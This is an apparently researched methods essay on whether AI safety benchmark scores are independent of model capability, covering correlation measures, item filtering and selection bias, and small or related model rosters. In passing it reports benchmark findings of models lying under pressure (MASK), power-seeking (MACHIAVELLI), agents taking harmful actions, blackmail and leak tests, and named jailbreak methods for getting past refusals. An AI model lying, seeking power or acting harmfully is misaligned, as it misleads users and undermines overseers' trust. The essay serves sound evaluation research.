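# Testing whether safety benchmarks stay independent of capability on later models

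## What it means for a safety benchmark to be independent of capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers, which lets researchers compare many models on the same test. Most benchmarks measure ability. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems. A safety benchmark has the same format, but its items test for behaviour that people want to prevent, such as helping with a crime or cheating in a game that rewards cheating. The score is usually a simple proportion. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely on pass/fail rates as their main or only measure.

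Some makers also claim that their safety scores are independent of general capability, meaning that more capable models don't tend to score higher or lower on safety. The usual evidence is a correlation across models, a number between −1 and 1 (or −100% and 100%) that is near zero when two scores don't tend to rise or fall together. For example, *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests models' inclination towards harmful behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where visitors vote on models' answers. The paper concludes that capability is "largely decoupled" from safety.

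### Why a score that rises with ability misleads

Developers keep making models more capable, regardless of any work on safety. If a safety benchmark's scores rise with capability, newer models will tend to score higher, and a reader cannot tell from the score whether the developer did any safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after the practice of presenting capability gains as safety gains.

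One of their examples is BBQ, a question-answering test for social bias. In half of the test the text leaves the answer open, and in the other half it supplies the answer. The second half mostly tests careful reading, and chat models' scores on it had a 76.8% correlation with capability in Ren and colleagues' study. BBQ's makers had included that half only for comparison with the first, but Google DeepMind used it as a safety metric. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that BBQ accuracy ranks models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do. They also found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial model releases.

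A rising score can still reflect a real improvement, since a model that reads better may make fewer unfair guesses about people. But the score doesn't show what caused the improvement, and it is a poor guide to what safety researchers should work on, because the next generation of models may score higher without their help.

Makers generally have to work to keep a safety benchmark independent of capability, with no trend in either direction, because some dangers grow with ability. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-5 is better than GPT-2 at almost everything, including weapon design, where GPT-2 could not have produced anything harmful. WMDP tests hazardous biological, chemical and cyber knowledge, and models that know more get a lower safety score. Among the 2024 chat models, that score had a correlation of −88.6% with capability.

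Independence from capability is a form of what psychologists call discriminant validity, which a test has when its results correlate only weakly with tests of different things. A benchmark can have it without convergent validity, which requires strong correlations with other tests of the same thing. For example, scoring models by coin toss would show no trend with capability, but the scores would contain no information about safety. Missing convergent validity is a real concern, because Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks filed under the same concept often correlate only weakly with one another. Ren and colleagues state explicitly that a low correlation with capability does not indicate a benchmark's quality.

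### How makers take capability out of a score

Sometimes the scoring rule does the work. Calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its actual rate of success, is a clean example because the algebra is short. Let $a(c)$ be the share of correct answers among those that a model gave with confidence $c$. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration on which lower is better, splits into two terms:

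$$\text{Brier} = \mathbb{E}\big[(a(c)-c)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[a(c)(1-a(c))\big].$$

Only the first term of the Brier score measures calibration. The second shrinks as the model approaches perfect accuracy, so a more capable model gets a better Brier score even if its confidence matches its results no better. On MMLU, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between accuracy and the Brier score (reversed, so that higher is better). When they dropped the second term and took the square root of the first, the correlation fell to 20.1%.

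*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates honesty from knowledge, but its honesty scores are still not independent of capability. The benchmark first puts a model in a situation that rewards a false statement about some fact, then asks it about the same fact several times without pressure. It counts a lie when the statement made under pressure contradicts the neutral answers, whether or not those answers were true. Across 27 models, accuracy was positively correlated with training compute (87.3%) and honesty was negatively correlated with it (−59.9%), so models trained with more compute tended to lie more.

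The alternative is to keep the scoring rule and choose which items to include. A maker writes more items than the benchmark needs, tests existing models on all of them, and discards those on which more capable models do clearly better or worse. The benchmark's construction roster is the set of models the maker uses to select items this way or to measure independence at launch.

The per-item check adapts item discrimination, a standard statistic from educational testing. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) defines it in the usual way, as the correlation, across models, between the score on one item and the total score on all the others. Exam-setters want this correlation to be high. A benchmark maker who wants independence from capability replaces the total score with a measure of general capability and looks for items where the correlation is near zero.

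Selection of this kind works because covariance (correlation before one divides by the spreads of the two scores) is additive. If a model's safety score $S$ is the average of its results $x_1,\dots,x_k$ on $k$ items, and $c$ is its capability, then

$$\mathrm{cov}(S,c)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{cov}(x_j,c).$$

When a benchmark's maker removes an item that has a positive covariance with capability, the sum of the item covariances falls. In an invented example, 60 of 100 items have a covariance of +0.02 with capability and the other 40 have −0.01, so the average is +0.008. If the maker removes 40 of the 60 positive items, the average over the remaining 60 items is zero, although none of those items is independent of capability.

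Such cancelling is plausible because scores on real safety tests can move in opposite directions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that models that do well on HarmBench, which gives points for refusing harmful requests, tend to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which gives points for answering harmless requests that look alarming. A pooled score could therefore stay level while the scores on both tests changed.

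Adversarial filtering, an older method of selecting items by how existing models perform, keeps the items that a chosen model gets wrong. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, warned that this can remove trivially easy items without ensuring that the remaining items form a valid test. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) showed, in experiments with 18 models, that the ranking of models on the filtered items depended on which model was used as the filter. It recommended against using that same model to measure how hard the items are.

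### The capability score and the capability correlation

Any claim that a safety benchmark is independent of capability requires a numerical measure of general capability. To build one, Ren and colleagues (2024) started with a table $B$ that has a row for each of $m$ models and a column for each of $b$ capability benchmarks. Their main analysis used $m = 26$ chat models (models fine-tuned to converse and follow instructions) and $b = 12$ benchmarks, including tests of common sense, science, medicine and mathematics. They rescaled each column to mean 0 and variance 1 so that no benchmark would count for more because its scores were more spread out.

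Next they computed the first principal component of the table. This is the set of $b$ weights, with squares summing to 1, for which the weighted sums of the columns differ most from model to model. Each model's weighted sum is its capability score:

$$\text{capability score}_i = (B\cdot PC_1)_i .$$

Rescaling gives every column the same variance, so a benchmark gets a large weight by correlating with the others. The models' scores ranged from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct down to −7.56 for the smallest Qwen 1.5 chat model, and they are meaningful only relative to the other models in the table.

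This single number captured 70.8% of the variance in the twelve benchmarks, a large share, but it left out nearly 30% of the differences between models. The capability score had a correlation of only 61.5% with results on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 89.7% for the medical exam questions of MedQA, so it is a weaker measure of mathematical ability than of most other abilities the benchmarks test.

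In the last step Ren and colleagues ran the same models on a safety benchmark, turned the scoring round where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and computed Spearman's correlation between safety score and capability score. Spearman's version uses only the order of the models. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s rank on safety and its rank on capability, and there are no ties, it equals

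$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)} .$$

The result is the benchmark's capability correlation. To judge whether a correlation was large, they compared it with the 81.5% correlation between scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, and with the 67.5% average correlation among their own capability benchmarks. They treated anything below 40% as low, a rule of thumb that doesn't follow from either comparison.

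They repeated the exercise, capability score included, on 27 base models, which have not been through chat fine-tuning. Some of the results:

| Safety benchmark | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | 82.2% | 70.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI (utility score) | −49.9% | −48.3% |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | −31.4% | −79.2% |
| HarmBench, TAP jailbreaks | −42.8% | −78.7% |
| HarmBench, GCG jailbreaks | −28.4% | −61.5% |
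| BBQ, ambiguous half | −37.3% | 30.8% |

ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise everyday moral norms, which depends largely on knowledge that more capable models have more of. MACHIAVELLI tracks power-seeking and harmful choices as models play text adventure games. The three jailbreak sets combine harmful requests with methods for getting past a model's refusals: human-written templates, prompts generated and refined by another language model (TAP), and character strings found by optimisation (GCG).

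Ren and colleagues class MACHIAVELLI and all three jailbreak sets as having low correlations, which shows that their threshold works in one direction only. That is reasonable for their purpose, because nobody can pass off a bigger model as a safer one on a test where bigger models do worse. But a correlation of −49.9% is far from zero, and anyone who claims independence has to rule out a strong correlation in either direction. The stricter term "capability-flat" describes a benchmark whose capability correlation lies within a stated margin of zero on either side. With a margin of 40%, the human-written and GCG jailbreaks would count as flat among the chat models, while MACHIAVELLI and, narrowly, the TAP jailbreaks would not.

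Around half of the safety benchmarks had high correlations with capability across the 26 chat models, which were open-weight releases from 2023 and early 2024, such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5. GPT-4o, a leading commercial model of the time, appears only in an appendix, where its capability score is clearly above all of theirs. These results don't establish whether the same benchmarks would correlate highly with capability among the models of late 2026.

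### What the number describes

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) announced the paper on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter called shash42 objected that the correlation with capability seemed to measure "how AI progress has been in the past" and to reveal little about the benchmark itself. More capable models tend to be newer, and newer models may have had more safety training, which would produce a positive correlation whatever the benchmark's items were like. If developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their strongest models, the negative correlation on weapons-knowledge tests would turn positive. shash42 added that a benchmark's maker could artificially lower the correlation by choosing which models to include.

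The base-model column in the table above is good evidence for this objection. The jailbreak items and most of the model families are the same in both columns, yet the correlation for human-written jailbreaks goes from −79.2% in base models to −31.4% in chat models, so it is not a property of the items alone. On the ambiguous half of BBQ, the correlation changes sign. It barely changes for MACHIAVELLI's utility score, however, and adamk, a co-author of the paper, remarked that the differences between base and chat models were smaller and less consistent than the team had expected.

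adamk did not dispute the main point. The correlation, adamk replied, depends on the choice of capability benchmarks and on the set of models, and "we don't claim that correlations observed for one set of models will persist" among more capable models or models with new safety techniques. adamk suggested computing it separately for each class of models, meaning models that developers made with a similar mix of training techniques, and pointed to the paper's own recommendation that researchers regularly reassess how far safety benchmarks are entangled with capability as training methods change. A footnote to the post makes the same concession and gives TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, as a case where the relation had already strengthened.

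Another commenter, nostalgebraist, asked how much the safety score changes, which the correlation doesn't measure. Spearman's correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so if models rank the same on safety as on capability, a benchmark gets 100% whether its scores rise from 50 to 51 or from 10 to 90. Only the second benchmark would be much help in advertising a bigger model as a safer one. adamk agreed that the spread of scores across models matters and that the paper could have been more explicit about it.

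The reply to shash42 is fair, but it is hard to reconcile with the post's own advice. adamk and colleagues urge researchers to work on safety problems that are disentangled from capability because these "will likely persist in future models (e.g., GPT-5)". That forecast requires the correlation to hold, at least roughly, for models that nobody had yet tested, which adamk declined to claim. adamk called the correlations a practical starting point for working out which safety problems will persist with scale. Perhaps they are, but testing later models is the only way to find out how good a starting point they are.

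### In-sample and prospective flatness

"This benchmark is independent of capability" can mean two things. Let $\rho(M)$ be a benchmark's capability correlation on a set of models $M$, and let $\delta$ be the margin within which a correlation still counts as flat. In-sample flatness means that $|\rho(M_0)|<\delta$, where $M_0$ is the construction roster, the models that the maker has already tested. Anyone with the same scores can check this by calculating the correlation. Prospective flatness means that $|\rho(M_1)|<\delta$, where $M_1$ is the later cohort, the models released after the maker fixed both the items and the method of analysis. When the maker publishes the benchmark, prospective flatness is a prediction that nobody can yet check.

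Testing on models that a benchmark's maker set aside during construction falls between the two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this when they cut eight safety benchmarks down to short tests. They chose the items using a random three-quarters of their models, measured how well the short tests reproduced the full scores on the remaining quarter, and repeated this over 20 random splits. This guards against items that suit only the models used to pick them. But the held-out models come from the same developers and the same period as the rest, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that their results do not show that the same items will stay informative for future models.

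A failed prediction of flatness would not by itself count against the benchmark. In shash42's example, developers remove dangerous knowledge from their strongest models, which changes the sign of the correlation on a weapons-knowledge test. The test correctly shows that these models are safer in that respect, but the claim that its scores are independent of capability fails.

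## Why filtering makes a benchmark look flat on the models used to build it

Suppose a maker writes 900 candidate items for a safety benchmark, runs 23 existing models on all of them, and keeps the 100 items whose results correlate most weakly with the models' capability. The finished benchmark will be flat on those 23 models because the average score's covariance with capability is the average of the items' covariances, and the maker has removed every item with a large one. This flatness confirms that the maker filtered correctly, but it would be much the same whether the 100 items are really unrelated to capability or only looked unrelated on these 23 models.

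A correlation involves one more step than a covariance, because it also divides by how widely the scores vary. An average over many items varies less from model to model than a single item does, unless the items all rise and fall together, so the division magnifies whatever trend the filter leaves behind. Take $k$ items with equal spread, an average correlation $\bar r$ with capability, and an average correlation $q$ with one another. Then

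$$\mathrm{corr}(S,c)=\frac{\bar r}{\sqrt{q+(1-q)/k}} .$$

With 100 items and $q=0.2$, the total score's correlation with capability is 2.2 times the items' average correlation, $\bar r$. This hardly matters on the models used to build the benchmark, where filtering has reduced $\bar r$ to almost zero, but it matters a good deal on later models.

This arithmetic holds only approximately for Spearman's correlation, which Ren and colleagues use, because a model's rank on the total is not the sum of its ranks on the items. In an invented example, five models evenly spaced in capability score 50, 52, 54, 40 and 56 on safety, from weakest to strongest. The covariance is zero, and so is Pearson's correlation, but Spearman's is 0.4 because four of the five scores rise in order and ranks don't reflect how far the fourth score fell. Without such outliers, the two correlations are usually close.

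Statisticians call this circular analysis, or double dipping, which means using the same data to choose what to examine and then to test it. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes researchers who record neurons before and after an intervention, find no overall change, and then sort the neurons by how active they were at the start. The neurons that began quiet seem to have become more active, but some were quiet at first only by chance, so their activity would have risen without the intervention. Similarly, an item may show no trend with capability on 23 models partly by chance, so on new models its correlation will tend to move back towards the average of the candidate items.

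### How much of the trend returns

The size of that movement follows from a short calculation. Call an item's true correlation $\theta_j$: the correlation with capability that it would show across a very large number of models of the same kind as those in the construction roster. On a small roster the maker observes $r_j$, which is $\theta_j$ plus a chance error with variance $s^2$. Across all the candidate items, let the true correlations have mean $m$ and variance $t^2$. If both the true correlations and the errors follow normal distributions, the best estimate of an item's true correlation is

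$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_j\mid r_j]=\frac{s^2\,m+t^2\,r_j}{t^2+s^2},$$

which for an item observed at exactly zero becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_j\mid r_j=0]=m\cdot\frac{s^2}{t^2+s^2}.$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls each observed value towards the group average, and pulls harder when the measurement is noisier. This makes sense because an item can show zero dependence on ability either when it has none or when chance hid it. If most of the candidate items depend on ability, many of the zeros will be due to chance.

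Suppose the true correlations of the 900 candidates average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2. For $n$ models, the usual approximation for the error of a correlation near zero is $s=1/\sqrt{n-3}$, which is about 0.224 for 23 models. A candidate with an observed correlation of zero then has an expected true correlation of $0.4\times 0.05/(0.04+0.05)$, or about 0.22. About 100 of the 900 candidates will have an observed correlation between −0.1 and 0.1 on the construction roster, but only about one in five of those will have a true correlation in that range.

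Because of the magnification described above, the benchmark's total score correlates with capability more strongly than the per-item average of 0.22. If the 100 retained items have an average correlation of 0.2 with one another, the total score's true correlation with capability is about 0.49. If that average is 0.1, the figure is about 0.67, because the parts of the items unrelated to capability cancel more completely in the total score. On the construction roster, the same benchmark would show a correlation of about 0.03.

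Filtering still reduces the benchmark's correlation with capability, but by much less than its maker would report. The 900 candidate items had an average true correlation of 0.4 with capability. If their average correlation with one another was 0.3, a benchmark made of all 900 would have had a capability correlation of about 0.73. Filtering lowers that to about 0.49.

The average of all 900 observed correlations estimates $m$, and their variance (0.09 in this example) minus $s^2$ estimates $t^2$. Anyone who keeps the results for the discarded items can therefore estimate, before the benchmark's release, how much of the trend will return on later models.

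The example assumes that the models are independent draws from one population, that every item has the same spread, and that the bell curve still holds two standard deviations below the candidates' average, where a true zero lies. It also assumes that the error on each item is unrelated to the errors on the others. This is false, but correcting it changes the answer less than one might expect. If a sixth of the error variance is common to all items, the expected correlation of the total falls from 0.49 to about 0.45, but the actual correlation also varies by about 0.1 in either direction from one roster to another.

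### Why more items do not help

Adding items does not make a filtered benchmark less correlated with capability, although it often helps with noise in a test. With $q=0.2$ and 23 models, the expected true correlation with capability is about 0.42 for a filtered benchmark of 10 items, 0.49 for 100 items and 0.50 for 1,000 items.

Averaging cancels errors that point in random directions, but after filtering, the errors tend to point the same way. The benchmark's maker kept the items on which chance had offset a positive correlation with capability, so averaging over more of them moves the average error toward the average offset instead of toward zero.

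The errors also have a common source, because every item's correlation comes from the same 23 models. If one of the strongest models is unusually unsafe because of a decision by its developer that nobody will repeat, it will fail items throughout the benchmark, and each of those items will look less favourable to capable models than it really is. Only adding more models can reduce this part of the error, because a thousand more items would measure this one model very precisely but still leave 23 points on the chart of safety against capability.

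A long benchmark can look more independent of capability than it is. With enough candidate items, its maker can bring the in-sample correlation as close to zero as they like, and a reported value of 0.00 looks like a precise measurement.

### An old problem in psychological testing

Psychologists who build tests met this problem long before language-model benchmarks existed. They usually wanted items that predicted some outcome, such as success in a job, so they kept the items that had correlated best with it. In 1950 Edward Cureton published a short paper on the problem called "Validity, Reliability, and Baloney". Hal Pashler, in a note posted by Gelman (2009) in *A longstanding principle in statistics*, summed up its question as what to make of validity measures "computed with the same data that were used to select out particular items". Pashler saw the same fault in brain-imaging studies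 that reported suspiciously high correlations, where the researchers had selected small volumes of brain tissue rather than test items. Selecting items and measuring the correlation on the same data pushes the correlation up in Cureton's case and towards zero in a capability-flat benchmark.

The remedy, fitting on one part of the data and testing on another, is about as old as the problem. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) traces it to the early 1930s, when Larson noted that regression results look better on the data that produced them than on new data. According to *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (2019), Cureton and three colleagues held a symposium on cross-validation in 1950, and one of them, Mosier, proposed splitting the sample in two and using each half to check the other, so that all the data was used.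 Test-builders still follow this principle. *Designing and evaluating tasks to measure individual differences in experimental psychology*, a tutorial, warns that items chosen for their high correlations may perform differently on a retest, and tells test-builders to run a second study on new people.

### Choosing items on some models and measuring on others

For a safety benchmark, the equivalent is to split the models used to build it. The maker chooses items using some of the models and measures the correlation with capability on the rest. Chance errors in the first group's results don't affect the second group's, so the measurement is free of selection error, though the items still contain it. In the example above, the correlation on the held-out models would be around its true value instead of near zero.

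Fonseca Rivera and colleagues provide direct evidence of how large selection error can be on real safety benchmarks. They fitted a statistical model in which each item has a discrimination, meaning how steeply the chance of a safe answer rises with a model's underlying safety. They then split their models at random into two halves, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and checked the discrimination of the same items in the other. Averaged over ten random splits, the items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench. Selecting items for flatness should produce less error than selecting for discrimination, because a fitted slope can be arbitrarily large by chance, while a correlation cannot exceed 1. But most of the apparent quality of the chosen items disappeared in the other half even though the full collection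 had 192 models, several times as many as the sets that Ren and colleagues used.

Splitting the models makes item selection noisier. If the maker chooses items on 12 of the 23 models, the expected true correlation per retained item rises from 0.22 to 0.29, and the other 11 models are too few to measure the result with any precision. The maker can instead use many repeated splits only to estimate the bias, and choose the final items on all 23 models. The estimate then describes the maker's procedure, not the exact items in the finished benchmark. The held-out models must also play no part in construction. A maker who sees a bad result on them, revises the items and tries again is filtering on those models too.

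A check that leaves models out may still not show whether item selection depends on the particular models used. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of early-grade literacy in Kiswahili and English, repeated its item selection 45 times, leaving out a different pair of its ten models each time, and recorded how often each item was selected. This is a useful measure of stability, but each run used eight of the same ten models, so an item selected because of a quirk of the panel could easily be selected every time. The paper also reports that the selected items rank the models exactly as the full pool does, but this comparison uses the same ten models. For English, matching rankings were almost guaranteed, because every model had answered the same 217 of the 377 candidate items correctly, and dropping items that every model gets right cannot change the ranking.

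The choice of held-out models also matters. *Benchmark^2* (2026) checked its selected items on three models that were not used in the selection, and their ranks changed little. All three were Qwen2.5 base models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Three sizes of one model family are easy to rank, so the check was very unlikely to fail.

Even a well-designed split cannot show how the benchmark will behave on new kinds of models, because an item's true correlation $\theta_j$ depends on the population of models. The correlation can change if developers change how they train models, as the gap between base and chat models on the human-written jailbreaks suggests.

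In autumn 2026, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) published a capability benchmark, *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*. They wrote 2,665 questions about everyday life in Taiwan and kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven chosen models got wrong. On those questions, the seven models scored between 46.9% and 74.6%. To check whether the filter had tailored the questions to these models, they repeated the selection with six of them and tested the one left out. Left-out models of middling strength scored within 3 percentage points of the other six, as did another middling model from outside the group. But about seven weeks after Huang and colleagues chose the seven models, 22 of the 108 models on their public leaderboard scored above the original seven's range, and the best scored 91.6%.

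They reasonably deny that the selection had failed, since the questions still put models in the right order. Their claim about the range of scores no longer holds, however, and they conclude that such claims need a date. A quiz can be difficult without being flat, and a stronger model would be expected to score higher on it. When they left out the strongest of the seven models in their own check, it scored 20.7 points above the average of the others, an early sign that the range might not hold for later models. A maker who wants some warning about later models would do better to hold out the newest or most capable models than a random selection. Another option is to hold out one developer at a time, as *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) does for nine organisations. These splits are harder to pass and more informative than random ones, but they still use only existing models.

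### When the bias is small

In the worked example, the problem comes from small rosters, and filtering on enough models would remove it, as the following figures show. They keep the candidates' mean at 0.4 and standard deviation at 0.2, and assume 100 retained items, all observed at zero.

| Models used for filtering | Expected true correlation per item | Total, if items correlate 0.2 with one another | Total, if items correlate 0.1 with one another |
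|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 23 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| 53 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 103 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 203 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

With about 200 models, the bias is small enough for most purposes. The tutorial on psychological tasks also recommends a minimum of 200, though of people rather than models. Collecting results from about that many models is now feasible, since Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 192. However, the benchmark maker would need more candidate items. Getting about 100 items between −0.1 and 0.1 takes 900 candidates with 23 models but about 1,440 with 203, because fewer items land near zero by chance.

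The bias depends on how $s^2$ compares with $t^2$, the real variation among the candidates, and not only on the number of models. If the standard deviation of the true correlations is 0.1 instead of 0.2, even 103 models leave an expected total correlation of about 0.44, because hardly any candidates are flat and most that look flat do so by luck. If the candidates start with an average correlation of 0.1 instead of 0.4, the bias with only 23 models is about 0.12. Filtering is therefore less risky when most items don't depend on ability to begin with, though it is also less necessary.

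The other reply is that the maker can correct for the bias by applying the shrinkage formula to each item before choosing. This is sound in principle, but in practice the correction was incomplete. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a version of it in their split-half test, adding a prior assumption that extreme discriminations are rare. It raised the share of discrimination that the top items kept from 28% to 68% on AdvBench and from 38% to 76% on HarmBench, so a quarter to a third of the apparent discrimination still disappeared.

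Such methods have less data to work with when there are few models. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) used data from 12 models and accounted for the uncertainty in each item's statistics when choosing items. At every subset size of 100 items or more, this did better than ignoring the uncertainty. But neither method reliably beat choosing items at random. The paper attributes this to measuring success against the ranking from the full set of items, which is plausible, since a large random subset will usually reproduce that ranking.

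The shrunken estimate is zero when an item's observed correlation with capability is $-m\,s^2/t^2$. With 23 models, that is −0.5, so an item would have to look strongly biased against capable models before anyone should expect it to be neutral. Only about one of the 900 candidates would look that way. With 203 models, the required value is −0.05, and about 15 of the 900 would reach it. Shrinkage gives the maker a more accurate estimate of each item, but the pool doesn't contain 100 flat items, so the maker would have to write different ones.

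These calculations also treat every model as independent evidence. Ten models that one developer trained on much the same data provide less evidence than ten independent ones, so the effective sample size of a set of 200 models may be well below 200.

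## What a small group of related models can show

Many claims that a safety benchmark is independent of capability are made without filtering the items. The makers write the items, run some models and find a weak correlation. This procedure does not push the correlation towards zero, but the set of models tested is a weakness. It is usually small, often includes several models from one developer, and may contain only models that are about equally capable.

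### Eight phone-use agents

*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that operate a smartphone for a user. Annotators carried out tasks on real Android phones, in more than 130 Chinese apps, and the researchers picked out 700 moments when the next action could do harm. In one example, the user wants to download a song and the screen shows a paid subscription. Asking the user before paying is safe, and tapping the subscribe button is unsafe. An agent may also do neither, such as by tapping an irrelevant part of the screen.

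A model that takes neither the safe nor the unsafe action causes no harm, but it doesn't show good judgement either, so Tang and colleagues count these cases separately. The distinction matters most for AutoGLM 9B, the weakest of their eight models. It took the unsafe action at 9.5% of the 684 moments in the main analysis, slightly less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model (10.4%). But it took the safe action at only 19.0% of them and did nothing useful at the other 71.5%. In another experiment with five models, hiding the screenshot cut the average rate of unsafe actions from 13.0% to 4.1% but raised the rate of failures to act from 35.3% to 77.0%.

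Harmful behavior can increase as models improve. In *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, DeepSeek-V3.2 failed to find a workable path less often than the older DeepSeek-V3 (13.8% against 26.1%) but had a higher rate of harmful execution (79.6% against 72.4%).

To compare safety with general ability, Tang and colleagues scored each model on 7,168 steps of ordinary phone use. This score correlated at 0.906 with how often a model took any relevant action, safe or unsafe, but at only 0.239 with the share of those actions that were safe. They conclude that general ability does not reliably predict safe choices.

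The result depends heavily on how one treats failures to act, and on a single model. The published rates give these correlations with general phone-use ability:

| Measure | All eight models | Without AutoGLM 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Took any relevant action | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Took the safe action | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Safe share of relevant actions | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Avoided the unsafe action | −0.01 | 0.70 |

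A conventional benchmark would report something like the last row, which appears to have no correlation with ability across all eight models but a strong one across the seven other than AutoGLM. There is no good reason to leave AutoGLM out, but a correlation that one model can change this much is not a firm result.

### An interval for the correlation

A correlation across eight models is an estimate of the correlation that a very large number of similar models would show. The usual way to put a range around it is Fisher's transformation:

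$$z=\frac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}.$$

Correlations cannot go beyond 1 or −1, so their errors are lopsided near the ends of the scale. On the $z$ scale the errors are roughly normal, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for $n$ models. A 95% interval is therefore $z \pm 1.96/\sqrt{n-3}$, and the inverse function, $r=\tanh z$, converts both ends back into correlations.

For $r=0.239$ and eight models, $z$ is 0.244 and its standard deviation is 0.447. The interval on the $z$ scale runs from −0.633 to 1.120, which corresponds to correlations from −0.56 to +0.81. The data are therefore compatible with safe choice falling quite steeply as ability rises, rising very steeply, or showing no trend. For a correlation of 0.906, the interval runs from 0.56 to 0.98, so eight models are enough to establish that a strong relation exists, though not that a relation is absent.

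Tang and colleagues report their correlations only descriptively, but their main point still holds. MobileAgent 3.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost the same on ordinary phone use (52.8% and 53.0%, although Claude's score used a looser rule for where a click may land). When they took a relevant action, MobileAgent's was safe 31.4% of the time and Claude's 88.0%. Nobody could have predicted this difference from their general ability. But this is a weaker claim than saying that safety stays flat as capability rises, because even a correlation of 0.7 between the two leaves about half the variance in safety unexplained.

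The interval for *PropensityBench* is nearly as wide. The paper reports a correlation of about 0.10 between capability and the rate of choosing a harmful tool, which becomes −0.10 when the score is reversed so that higher means safer. With 12 models, the interval runs from −0.64 to +0.50, so "largely decoupled" is too strong a description of the result.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* shows how much correlations vary across small sets of models. The correlation between two safety scores was −0.64 in the first seven models but +0.02 across all 18. When the researchers repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. If the scores were unrelated, chance would produce correlations that large about as often in sets of seven models.

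### Models from the same developer

Fisher's interval assumes that the models are independent, but models from one developer often share training data and safety policies, and some are versions of the same base model.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 349 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% for random guessing. With other factors held equal, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. Accurate models tended to share errors even when they came from different developers, so a set with one model from each company would not be fully independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families were worth about as much as two independent judges.

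Models from the same family don't always err in measurably more similar ways. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that errors on numerical estimation questions were correlated across models, but the correlation wasn't distinguishably stronger between models of the same family.

These studies concern which questions models get wrong. What matters for a capability correlation is whether one developer's models have similar overall scores. The intraclass correlation measures this: it is the share of the variance between models that comes from differences between developers. Suppose each developer contributes $k$ models, and the intraclass correlations are $\rho_c$ for capability and $\rho_s$ for safety. Then the variance of the estimated slope of safety on capability grows by a factor of about

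$$1+(k-1)\,\rho_c\,\rho_s .$$

Strictly, $\rho_s$ applies to the safety score after removing its trend with capability, but this makes little difference for a nearly flat benchmark. With five developers, four models each and both correlations at 0.5, the factor is $1+3\times0.25=1.75$, so the 20 models carry about as much information as 11 independent ones. If the observed correlation were zero, the interval would widen from ±0.44 to about ±0.59.

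The two intraclass correlations appear as a product because similarity within a developer distorts the slope only when it affects both scores. If a developer's models were all unusually safe but ranged from very weak to very strong, they would raise the fitted line without changing its slope. The penalty is larger for a simple average because its formula includes only one intraclass correlation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies that version to test prompts written from shared templates. With 25 prompts per template and an intraclass correlation of only 0.1, the effective sample size is 29% of the number of prompts.

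Each additional model from the same developers therefore helps less. In the example with five developers, ten models from each would count as about 15 independent models, and adding more from those five could never raise the count above 20. A benchmark maker gains more by adding developers, or by choosing models from each developer that cover a wide range of ability.

Safety scores seem to cluster by developer. The 12 models in *PropensityBench* come from five developers, and their scores give an estimated intraclass correlation of about 0.6. The three Gemini models chose the harmful tool in 68% to 79% of scenarios, while the four OpenAI models did so in 11% to 46%. The estimate is rough because the two Qwen models were far apart, at 23% and 75%. If capability had an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the 12 models would count as about eight independent models, and the interval would run from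 about −0.75 to +0.65.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* found a similar pattern after adjusting for capability. Among developers with at least three models, differences between developers accounted for about 34% of the variation in models' ranks on avoiding blackmail and leaks, and 57% on resisting jailbreaks.

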